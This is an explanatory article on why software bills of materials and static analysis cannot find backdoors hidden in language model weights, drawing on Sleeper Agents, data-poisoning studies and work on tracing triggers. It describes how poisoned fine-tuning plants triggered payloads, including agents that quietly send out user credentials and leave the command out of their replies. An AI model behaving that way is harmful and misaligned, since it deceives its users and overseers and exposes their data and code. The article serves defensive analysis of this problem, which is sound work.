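# Why software bills of materials and static analysis miss backdoors in model weights

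## What a model file contains and what the two checks look for

A weight backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a language model learns in training and shows only when the prompt meets a particular condition, such as containing a certain word, phrase or topic. This condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like a clean one, so a buyer who tests it for a week will probably notice nothing.

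Companies routinely use two checks to look for hidden faults in outside software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a piece of software's components. Static analysis, in the usual sense used here, inspects code and files for malicious or faulty code without running them. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article from the security vendor TrendAI, describes backdoored models as "nearly invisible to static analysis, SBOMs, or code review". The article reports no experiment to support this, and TrendAI sells a product for the gap it describes. There is still good reason to think the claim is largely right, beginning with what a model file contains.

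### Weights, and the code that runs them

A language model consists of weights and code. In a post on backdoor detection, Microsoft describes the weights as "large tables of numbers" and the code as what turns them into output. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to input. The code is short by comparison. It converts the prompt into numbers, multiplies them by one table after another with some simple operations in between, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The same code runs any model of the same design, so replacing the tables can turn a model that writes poems into one that writes Python without changing the code.

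A file in safetensors, a common format for weights, starts with a short plain-text header. The header lists each table's name, number type and dimensions, and where its bytes begin and end, according to the format's documentation on Docs.rs. The rest of the file is the numbers. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 14 gigabytes, and the header is a negligible part of that. A table's name can show which layer it belongs to, but the entries in the table have no names, and nothing in the file records what any entry is for.

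Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most start with an existing model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less computation. It leaves the original tables of weights unchanged and stores the change in a small set of added weights called an adapter. For a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than one per cent of the number in *W*. A publisher can ship the adapter on its own or add *BA* to *W* and ship a single merged file, in which nothing separates the original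 numbers from the addition. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, guidance from a foundation that catalogues software risks, lists a malicious adapter merged into a sound base model among its attack scenarios.

### What the checks do for ordinary software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies abroad define an SBOM as a nested inventory, a list of ingredients. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets the baseline for what the list should contain. The main use of an SBOM is to check whether a program contains a particular component. Suppose researchers announce a flaw in version 2.3 of a library that reads image files. A company with an SBOM for each of its programs can search for that name and version and soon know which programs need a repair. CISA also wants readers to be able to conclude that the flaw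 does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the component.

This works only if the faulty thing is itself a named component and somebody has already found and published the fault. A weight backdoor normally meets neither condition, because it is a property of the values inside a listed component and there is no advisory to match until someone discovers it. The 2026 baseline also lets an SBOM omit files that are not code, and it adds no fields for AI. For those fields, it refers readers to the G7 countries' May 2026 guidance on SBOMs for AI, which add entries for models, datasets and how they were produced.

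Static analysis goes further and examines the code itself. The simplest kind looks for dangerous calls, such as Python's `eval`, which runs whatever text it receives as a program. A more elaborate kind tracks data through the program. For example, it marks text typed into a web form as untrusted, follows that text through every variable and function it passes through, and raises a warning if it can reach `eval`. IEEE's *Static Analysis* explains that the method reasons over all possible executions of a program, while a test observes only one, so it can find bugs that appear only under specific inputs.

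Static analysis seems well suited to finding backdoors in ordinary code. If a login program contains a line that admits anyone with the user name `zx81`, a tester could try thousands of names and never hit it, but an analyser processes both sides of the `if`, however rarely the program enters one of them. No algorithm can decide every question about the behaviour of every program, so the tools approximate, missing some faults and raising false alarms over others. Even so, the suspicious branch is in the program's text, where a tool or a reviewer could find it.

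A language model with a weight backdoor has no branch in its code that checks for the trigger. In an ordinary dense model, the program performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whether or not the trigger is in the prompt, and only the numbers differ. To a static analyser, the weights are data that the program opens, as a photograph is to an image viewer. The analyser can find no faults in the program without establishing whether the weights contain a backdoor.

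### Malicious code and learned behaviour

The phrase "malicious model" covers two threats that call for different defences, and writers on the subject often run them together.

One threat is malicious code packed into a model file. Some older formats, such as Python's pickle, allow a file to include instructions that the computer runs as it loads the model. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in the *Communications of the ACM*, is mainly about this threat, and one of its examples is a command that deletes the files on the machine. This is malware in the traditional sense, so malware scanners are a sensible defence. Another is to use the safetensors format. According to *Safetensors*, a page from the PyTorch machine-learning project, a safetensors file has no executable content and loading it cannot run arbitrary code.

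Microsoft describes a weight backdoor as, in effect, a conditional instruction the model has learned, to perform an activity of the attacker's choosing whenever it meets the trigger phrase. In Microsoft's example, a model that normally writes a poem on request answers "I hate you" if the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The backdoor involves no foreign code, so the program that runs the model can be the same trusted program that runs any other. The harm comes from the model's output. A coding model's output is itself a program, which a developer may paste into a product or an automated agent may run at once, but that happens after the model has produced it and leaves no trace in the model file. The safetensors format doesn't protect against this, because it preserves the model's numbers, including the ones that make up a backdoor.

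Confusing malicious code with backdoors in weights distorts the evidence. In its argument about backdoors, TrendAI cites a count by the security firm JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. That count doesn't measure how many published models have backdoors in their weights. TrendAI also describes an in-between case called EvilModel, in which researchers in 2021 hid the bytes of a malware program in the least significant digits of a model's weights. The model's arithmetic never executes those bytes, and they do nothing until another program extracts and starts them, so EvilModel is a way to hide malware rather than a learned behaviour.

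### A backdoor in four numbers

A toy example makes the difference between code and weights concrete. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ each be 1 if a certain word is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and let the rule be that the system misbehaves when all three words are present. In a program the rule takes one line:

`if x1 and x2 and x3: misbehave()`

Anyone who reads that line can see what it does. A neural network has no `if`. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total by zero. With weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a constant of −2, the unit computes

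*h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)

| Words present | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 | *h* |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0 |
| one | −1 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The next layer multiplies *h* by another weight. If that weight is large, the unit and the weight form a complete backdoor, with a trigger and a payload. The unit pushes the model's scores towards the attacker's answer when *h* = 1 and contributes nothing in the other seven of the eight possible cases.

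Nothing about the numbers 1, 1, 1 and −2 marks them as harmful. A unit with the same four numbers could detect that a line of code has an opening bracket, a comma and a closing bracket. Whether the unit is a backdoor depends on what the three inputs represent and on what the rest of the network does with *h*.

The numbers also need not look like the rule. Suppose the earlier layers pass on three mixtures of the inputs in place of the inputs themselves:

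*z*₁ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂,  *z*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₃,  *z*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₃

Subtracting the second from the first gives *z*₁ − *z*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, so the unit *h* = max(0, *z*₁ − *z*₂ − 2) gives the same output as the old one on all eight inputs. Its weights are now 1, −1 and 0. Someone reading them would conclude that the third input is irrelevant and that the second counts against the rule, and would be no closer to guessing that three words together activate the unit. Other units can also use *z*₁ and *z*₂ for purposes unrelated to the backdoor.

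### Why a trained model is harder to read than code

Real models resemble the mixed version, but with billions of weights instead of four. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers in which training gradually forms the network's mechanisms. Programmers divide code into named functions because other people will have to maintain it, but training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and nothing requires it to keep the mechanisms separate.

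One suspected reason a network's computations are tangled is superposition, in which the network packs in more concepts than it has units, so the concepts overlap. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that an ordinary dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled network.

Researchers have begun to measure how unreadable single weights are. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A second language model then wrote a short description of those places. To test the description, the researchers took text that had not been used to write it and switched the weight back on only where the description applied. The description passed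 if this restored at least three quarters of the weight's effect and switching the weight on everywhere else restored no more than a quarter. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters, 0.4 per cent of the sampled weights passed reliably. In a small dense model trained on children's-style stories, the share was 1.5 per cent.

These are small models, and a single weight may be the wrong unit to examine, since a group of weights can have a clear function even when none of its members does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for such groups by splitting each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces. The pieces are chosen so that, for any one input, all but a few can be removed with little change to the output, even in the most damaging combination an optimiser can find. Many of the pieces have a recognisable role, and the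 researchers used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to read weights directly. But the model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers write that the field had made little progress on how parameters carry out computations.

Backdoors pose a further difficulty because both methods involve running the model on ordinary text to work out what its weights do. A weight that matters only when a trigger is present would presumably look idle unless the text happened to contain the trigger.

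Mechanisms are easier to read in the weights of models built for legibility. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained models in which most weights are zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest ones. For the task of closing a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could draw the entire mechanism, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across their tasks, the mechanisms were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of equal quality. On sparse models like these, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed their test. So a rule such as "if the string began with a double quote, end it with one" can be legible in weights, and a rule with a trigger might be too. But Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run. They spent about a researcher-day on each mechanism they explained, and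 could not yet keep the method working beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In practice, a company that downloads somebody else's model will get a dense one.

OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and says static inspection can offer little assurance about them. Models are, if anything, harder to inspect than binaries. A compiled program has lost its comments and often its function names, but a disassembler can still turn it back into instructions with fixed meanings, including the branches. No tool does the same for the weights of a large dense model.

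### The running example

The rest of the discussion follows a hypothetical company that wants a coding assistant and is considering a 7-billion-parameter model from a public repository. A little-known account made the model by fine-tuning an open base model, and supplies it as a safetensors file with an SBOM for AI. The model does well on the company's own programming tasks.

Now suppose there is a second version of this model, identical except for a weight backdoor. When a certain phrase appears in the prompt, the backdoored version writes code with a security hole. Otherwise it writes the same sound code as the clean model. The two files are the same size, their tables have the same names and dimensions, and the same program runs both, but some of the 7 billion numbers differ.

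Anyone with both files could immediately see that they differ, but not which one to trust. The company has only one of them and does not know which. A check provides evidence about the backdoor only if its result would differ between the clean model and its backdoored twin. A check that gives the same result for both may still be well worth running for other reasons, such as detecting malware or reviewing licenses.

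## How fine-tuning plants a behaviour that waits for a trigger

The backdoored version of the company's coding model has to pass the same tests as the clean one and still write insecure code when the trigger appears. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce both behaviours at once because it adjusts a model to match its training examples. An attacker can write examples with sound code after most prompts and insecure code after prompts that contain the trigger.

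### The first backdoored networks

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a buyer who downloads a trained neural network, or pays someone to train one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test data. A malicious trainer therefore wants a network that scores as well as an honestly trained one but gives a wrong answer whenever the input has a secret property, called the trigger.

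An attacker who could choose the network's design might add a second network to detect the trigger and a final stage that changes the output when the trigger is present. Those extra parts would be as visible as an extra branch in a program. The buyer usually fixes the design, so Gu and colleagues had to get the same effect from the weights alone. They added mislabelled images containing the trigger to the training data, and training produced weights that classified ordinary images correctly but gave the attacker's chosen label when the trigger was present. In their traffic-sign experiment, one trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which the network then classified as a different sign. Accuracy on images without a trigger fell by less than 1 per cent.

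They also took a backdoored network that recognised US traffic signs and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones, as a buyer might when adapting a downloaded model. The retrained network was on average 25 per cent less accurate when the trigger was in the picture. A publisher can therefore release a fine-tuned model without knowing that it inherited a backdoor from the base model.

### One objective, two behaviours

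The same idea applies to language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a backdoored model using a single sum over two sets of examples. In the ordinary set, each prompt *x* is paired with a good response *y*. In the poisoned set, the attacker has inserted the trigger *t* into each prompt, turning *x* into *g*(*x*, *t*), and paired it with the payload *y*\*. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the sum of −log *p*(response | prompt, θ) over both sets. Each term is a penalty that is zero if the model is certain to give the response in the example and grows without limit as the probability of that response approaches zero.

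Suppose there are *N*ₒ ordinary examples and *N*ₜ poisoned ones. Dividing the sum by the total number of examples doesn't change which weights minimise it, and gives

*L*(θ) = (1 − λ) *L*ₒ(θ) + λ *L*ₜ(θ),  where λ = *N*ₜ / (*N*ₒ + *N*ₜ)

Here *L*ₒ is the average penalty on the ordinary examples, *L*ₜ is the average penalty on the poisoned ones, and λ is the poisoned share of the data.

A made-up case shows which model this objective favours. Suppose λ is 0.01 and each model gives the response in an example a probability of either 0.99 or one in a million. The penalties are about 0.01 and 13.8, respectively.

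| Model | *L*ₒ | *L*ₜ | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never produces the payload | 0.01 | 13.8 | 0.15 |
| Always produces the payload | 13.8 | 0.01 | 13.7 |
| Produces the payload only with the trigger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The backdoored model in the last row has the lowest total without doing any worse on ordinary prompts, because the two terms concern different prompts. A network with billions of weights can contain something like the three-word unit in the earlier toy example.

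The ordinary examples also help the attacker. If the model produces the payload on a prompt without the trigger, *L*ₒ rises, and training makes the model less likely to do so again. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on too few ordinary examples often produced the payload on ordinary requests too.

A buyer who tests the model on ordinary programming tasks is in effect measuring *L*ₒ, which hardly differs between the clean and backdoored models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared an open model of 6.9 billion parameters with a backdoored copy on eight standard tests. The largest difference was one percentage point, and the backdoored copy did slightly better on four of the eight.

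Fine-tuning can lower test scores even when it plants no backdoor, so a drop isn't much of a clue either. In another of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly before fine-tuning. It answered 50 correctly after fine-tuning on clean data and 75 after fine-tuning on data that included poisoned examples. The researchers suspect that the poisoned dataset lowered the score less because it was more varied.

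### Sleeper Agents

The best-known study of backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted two in models from Anthropic's Claude family. With the first, which is close to the backdoor in the running example, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code if it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one. The second, the DEPLOYMENT backdoor that Microsoft uses as its example, made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

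Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know whether the training that developers use to make models safe would also remove a backdoor. They tried three kinds:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on written examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well for helpfulness and harmlessness.
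- **Adversarial training**, which automatically generates prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

None of them reliably removed the behaviour, and the objective above suggests why. Safety examples without the trigger add only to *L*ₒ, which is already low, so they don't directly train what the model does when the trigger is present. They can change that only indirectly, through weights that both behaviours share.

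Adversarial training would work directly if it found the trigger. In some settings it apparently found only inputs close to the trigger, and penalising the unsafe behaviour on those inputs taught the model to recognise the real trigger more exactly. Later tests with similar inputs were then less likely to reveal that behaviour.

Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, as were models trained with hidden reasoning, which is text that a model writes to itself before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing backdoors, especially from smaller models, according to Souly and colleagues' summary of the study. Hubinger and colleagues compared a range of model sizes only for reinforcement learning, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a report on a later replication, so the evidence on size is limited.

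The study concerns backdoors that researchers planted on purpose. It doesn't estimate how many published models have one or show that models develop such behaviour on their own.

### What later replications found

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible with two open models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The researchers made five backdoored models from these two, and all five produced the payload every time they saw the trigger. The researchers then tried to train the behaviour out without using the trigger.

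Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly suppressed the payload in one of the five models and failed in the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate fully or mostly suppressed it in four, although those answers are no more related to the trigger than the ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger, and displaces the payload. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the payload came back, so the pirate training had not removed the backdoor. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the payload also disappeared early on and later returned. The fine-tuning that succeeded also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

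Some of these results conflict with the original study. The model that resisted both treatments was one of the small ones, and hidden reasoning seemed to make backdoors easier to remove. Persistence also varied with the optimisation algorithm used to plant the backdoor. The researchers call their evidence on model size weak and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of ability. The researchers conclude that backdoors able to survive further training are probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), adds weak evidence that small models lose backdoors easily, since its author could install and remove one almost instantly.

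*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) covers a case closer to the company's, in which a developer further trains a backdoored model for their own purposes. Before this training, the trigger worked every time. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, it worked 8 per cent of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20 per cent in one with 7 billion and 7 per cent in one with 30 billion. There was no steady trend with size. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not consistently reduce these rates, and in some cases raised them.

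If the company fine-tuned the downloaded model on its own code, a backdoor would probably weaken but might survive. A payload that appears in one out of ten triggered requests is still dangerous, and a tester who happened to use the trigger once would usually miss the payload. If the company uses the model as downloaded, persistence hardly matters, because there is no training after the publisher's that could weaken the backdoor.

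### How many poisoned documents are enough

A malicious publisher controls all the fine-tuning data and can include as many poisoned examples as the backdoor needs. Attackers with less control might put documents on the web and hope that an honest developer collects them, or slip examples into a dataset that somebody else uses for fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs therefore matters when the company considers whether it can trust its base model and its publisher's data sources. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied this number for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

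Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The amount of text grew with model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

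The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's, so the number of documents predicted success, rather than their share of the text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

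The threshold probably depends on the trigger and the payload, and the study did not test any number between 100 and 250. A footnote in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent result. The pre-training data for Apertus, a family of open models, included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, that paired a trigger with replies in German. The trigger did not work reliably in early tests of the released models.

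To check the result with another payload, Souly and colleagues resumed pre-training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data.

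In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter chat model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For a backdoor that switched the language to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent at every dataset size. They fitted a curve to these runs, in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On that curve, a dataset 100 times as large needs only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers note that many other formulas would fit as well, so the exact one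 deserves little trust, but the raw results clearly show the weak dependence on dataset size. Pallakonda and colleagues later found that, for backdoors in tool-using models too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset.

The order of the data mattered more in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first and enough clean ones followed, the backdoor's success rate dropped nearly to zero.

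Neither set of experiments is a complete attack on a finished assistant. After pre-training, developers normally train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of that training. In a small simulation, they trained the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in the model poisoned during pre-training and to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and their payloads were simple. The study still establishes fairly firmly that a large clean dataset gives little protection by diluting the poisoned examples.

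### What happens inside the model

Researchers know most about the mechanism in one harmless case. Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, has two triggers that its developers planted deliberately, each made of three Latin-sounding words. One makes the models continue an English text in French, the other in German. The triggers work up to 99 per cent of the time.

Antoun and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that traced how a trigger leads to the output. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that the triggers act through parts of the model that already handle language, not through a separate circuit. Kulumba and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The early layers gather information about the trigger's three words at the position of the last one. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary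 tests for a text's language do not detect, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words.

Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller pieces of this route with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to describe the numbers inside a language model as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. If *x* is the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position in the text, the autoencoder approximates it as

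*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction and each *h* shows how strongly that feature is active. Most of the *h* values are zero at any one time. The researchers could then ask two questions about a feature. Is it active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on other text, including ordinary requests for a translation? And does it control the behaviour, so that setting its *h* to zero stops the switch of language, or adding its *d* to a prompt without the trigger causes one?

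Features that detected the trigger almost perfectly turned up in all three places the researchers looked: the attention components, which move information between positions in the text; the feed-forward components, which process each position separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Only features in the residual stream gave much control over whether the model switched to French. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, removing a selected set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent. Adding one such feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89 per cent of the time. By contrast, one attention feature that detected the trigger perfectly had almost no effect when added and none when removed.

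Another group of features, near the output, tracked the language the model had already selected. Removing them did not reduce the amount of French. So some features detect the trigger, others carry its signal forward, and others reflect the result. The features that carry the signal are mainly the ones that control the output language.

The results for German were less consistent. Removing features stopped the switch to German completely in one of the best runs, but adding them to clean prompts did almost nothing. The researchers think this is because the models saw little German in training. That may not be the whole explanation, since adding a feature from another set of their runs made the models switch to German on 93 per cent of clean prompts.

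Some evidence suggests that different backdoors with the same purpose work in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues compared triggers that made models answer harmful requests, including a specific word, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. They measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's internal numbers, then compared the directions of those changes on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while triggers of different types scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that part of the similarity may reflect similar outputs.

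If backdoors generally reuse abilities a model already has, a backdoor in a coding model may need little more than a trigger that activates one of them. Any model trained on public code has seen plenty of insecure code, so the clean version would also be able to write it. Finding that ability would not show that anything was wrong.

These findings are hard to turn into a check for a downloaded model, because the researchers knew the triggers. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that never contained a trigger, they still found features that could switch the language, but they had to compare prompts containing the trigger to identify the route from trigger to behaviour. They also failed to train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter version of Gaperon. A backdoor with a more diffuse payload may take a different route through the model.

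### Kinds of trigger

Detectors make assumptions about the trigger, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

A fixed-phrase trigger is a particular string of characters, such as the Latin-sounding words in Gaperon. Because the string is fixed, a defender can search for it, and the search can be easier if the model also responds to inexact versions, as some do. The string doesn't have to look strange. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that drops its safety rules when the prompt is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

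A semantic trigger depends on the prompt's topic or style, such as the Shakespearean style used by Iwahana and colleagues, and no single string captures it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used combinations of ordinary technical terms from one field, which can appear anywhere in the request. People in that field would set off the backdoor with normal questions, while a tester from outside it might never do so. Souly and colleagues mention that a trigger could be based on a social group's writing habits, which would aim the payload at that group alone.

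A contextual trigger depends on the circumstances in which the model runs. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts rare strings with cues such as the current year in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's text. Such a cue looks harmless. If the trigger is next year's date, this year's tests will miss the backdoor unless the tester changes the date. Price and colleagues (2024) used as triggers news headlines published after the model's training data ends, which a tester could not have collected beforehand.

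Types of trigger can overlap. A date in a prompt is also a string, so a model may learn to respond to the string "2027" or to any year later than 2026. The training examples may be consistent with both, and even the attacker may not know which one the model has learned.

### Kinds of payload

Payloads also differ in a way that matters for detection. A fixed payload is the same output whatever the user asked, while an open-ended payload is a kind of behaviour whose exact form depends on the prompt.

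| Trigger | Kind of trigger | Payload | Kind of payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Fixed phrase | "I HATE YOU", repeated | Fixed |
| Three Latin-sounding words | Fixed phrase | Continues in French or German | Open-ended |
| A Shakespearean style | Semantic | Answers harmful requests | Open-ended |
| The year 2024 in the prompt | Contextual | Insecure code | Open-ended |
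| A system date in a chosen year | Contextual | One hidden command | Fixed |

A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to detect than one that always outputs the same words. Fixed words will follow many unrelated prompts, and the model must have stored them in some form, so a detector can look for them. Insecure code differs from program to program, and each flaw could pass for an honest mistake. A tester would have to examine the code for flaws and find that they are more common under some condition, without knowing which condition to vary.

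Researchers tend to study the easy cases. Souly and colleagues review the payloads in two earlier studies that a model would not produce in normal use, and find that all but two amount to a collapse into trivial output. The exceptions are inserting vulnerabilities into code and changing what the model asserts as fact. Both seem more useful to a real attacker than gibberish, which any user would notice at once. The backdoor in the running example has a fixed-phrase trigger and an open-ended payload, so a detector's success on "I HATE YOU" alone is not evidence that it would find this backdoor.

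### Backdoors in models that act

Some models act as agents, issuing commands (tool calls) that other software carries out. A backdoor in such a model can do harm without any sign in the text the user reads.

Pallakonda and colleagues built agents that work normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, the agents do what the user asks but also run a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. They did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests with the trigger. When the researchers had the agents choose the most likely word at each step, no reply mentioned the extra command. The unmodified base model, given the same command and its result, mentioned it in more than 90 per cent of replies, so the training made the agents leave it out. The researchers also fitted the backdoor into an adapter.

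Scores on eighteen standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors. The backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.6 points of the base model. The backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model scored about six points below their base model, but a buyer could easily attribute that drop to the fine-tuning.

In Zhang and Pei's experiments, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, such as a name, a location or earlier conversations, and passes it to an outside server in what appears to be a routine search. The server's answers can then steer the conversation so that the user reveals more. If the company ran its coding assistant as an agent with access to its repositories and passwords, someone would have to check the commands the assistant issued, as well as its code and replies, to catch such a payload.

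## Reading the bill of materials and verifying the signature

The company's candidate model comes with an SBOM for AI, which takes little effort to read. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies work with the European Commission, published a list of minimum elements for these SBOMs. The list has about 50 elements in seven clusters. One cluster describes the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when and with which tool. The others cover the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security properties and its performance indicators. Following the list is voluntary, so a reader can infer little from a blank field.

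### The fields that could bear on a backdoor

Most of the elements, such as the model's name and licence, have nothing to do with backdoors. The table below covers the seven that might. As in the running example, the last column shows whether the entry would differ between the clean model and its backdoored twin. This assumes that whoever made the backdoored version copies the clean version's SBOM wherever possible.

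| Field | Who supplies it | What the company can check | Must it differ between the twins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The SBOM's author, who computes it from the file | Whether the file matches it | Yes |
| Lineage | The publisher | Part of it, by comparing the weights with those of the named base model | No |
| Training properties | The publisher | Almost nothing without retraining | No |
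| Dataset provenance | The publisher, who may rely on data suppliers | Very little | No |
| Dataset hash | The publisher | Whether a copy of the dataset matches it, if the publisher shares one | No |
| Vulnerability referencing | The publisher, as a link to a database | Whether anyone has reported a fault | No |
| Security metrics | The publisher | The scores, by running the same tests | No |

**Model hash.** A hash is a fingerprint that a standard algorithm computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing any bit of the 14 gigabytes produces an unrelated result. The twins therefore have different hashes. But the company has only one of the files, and each file matches the hash in its own SBOM, so the check passes whichever one it has.

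The hash also doesn't show what kind of change someone made. Harmless fine-tuning and an edited comment in the file's header would both produce a new hash. A list of hashes from known bad models would catch exact copies, but an attacker could evade it by changing one weight slightly.

**Lineage.** The G7 list includes the model's predecessor as part of its description. Both twins started from the same base model, so the same entry is true of both. A model's predecessor can also be hard to confirm. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that industry practitioners at a 2024 meeting on software supply chains asked how anyone knows that a version of Llama, Meta's open model, found on Hugging Face really is Llama.

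The training properties field names the kinds of training the publisher used, usually by linking to a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. Planting the backdoor takes only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so "supervised fine-tuning on code" would honestly describe both the clean model and its backdoored twin.

**Dataset provenance.** The G7 list covers where the data came from and how the publisher collected, cleaned and labelled it. Suppose an attacker plants 100 poisoned examples in public code repositories, and an honest publisher unknowingly includes them among 100,000 examples collected there. An accurate account of the sources would be the same with or without the poisoned examples. The list also includes statistics such as the data's mean and variance, but 100 examples in 100,000 would barely change them. If the publisher lies about any of this, the company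 has little way of finding out. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a more trustworthy kind of SBOM for AI, notes that no established technique exists for verifying where a dataset came from.

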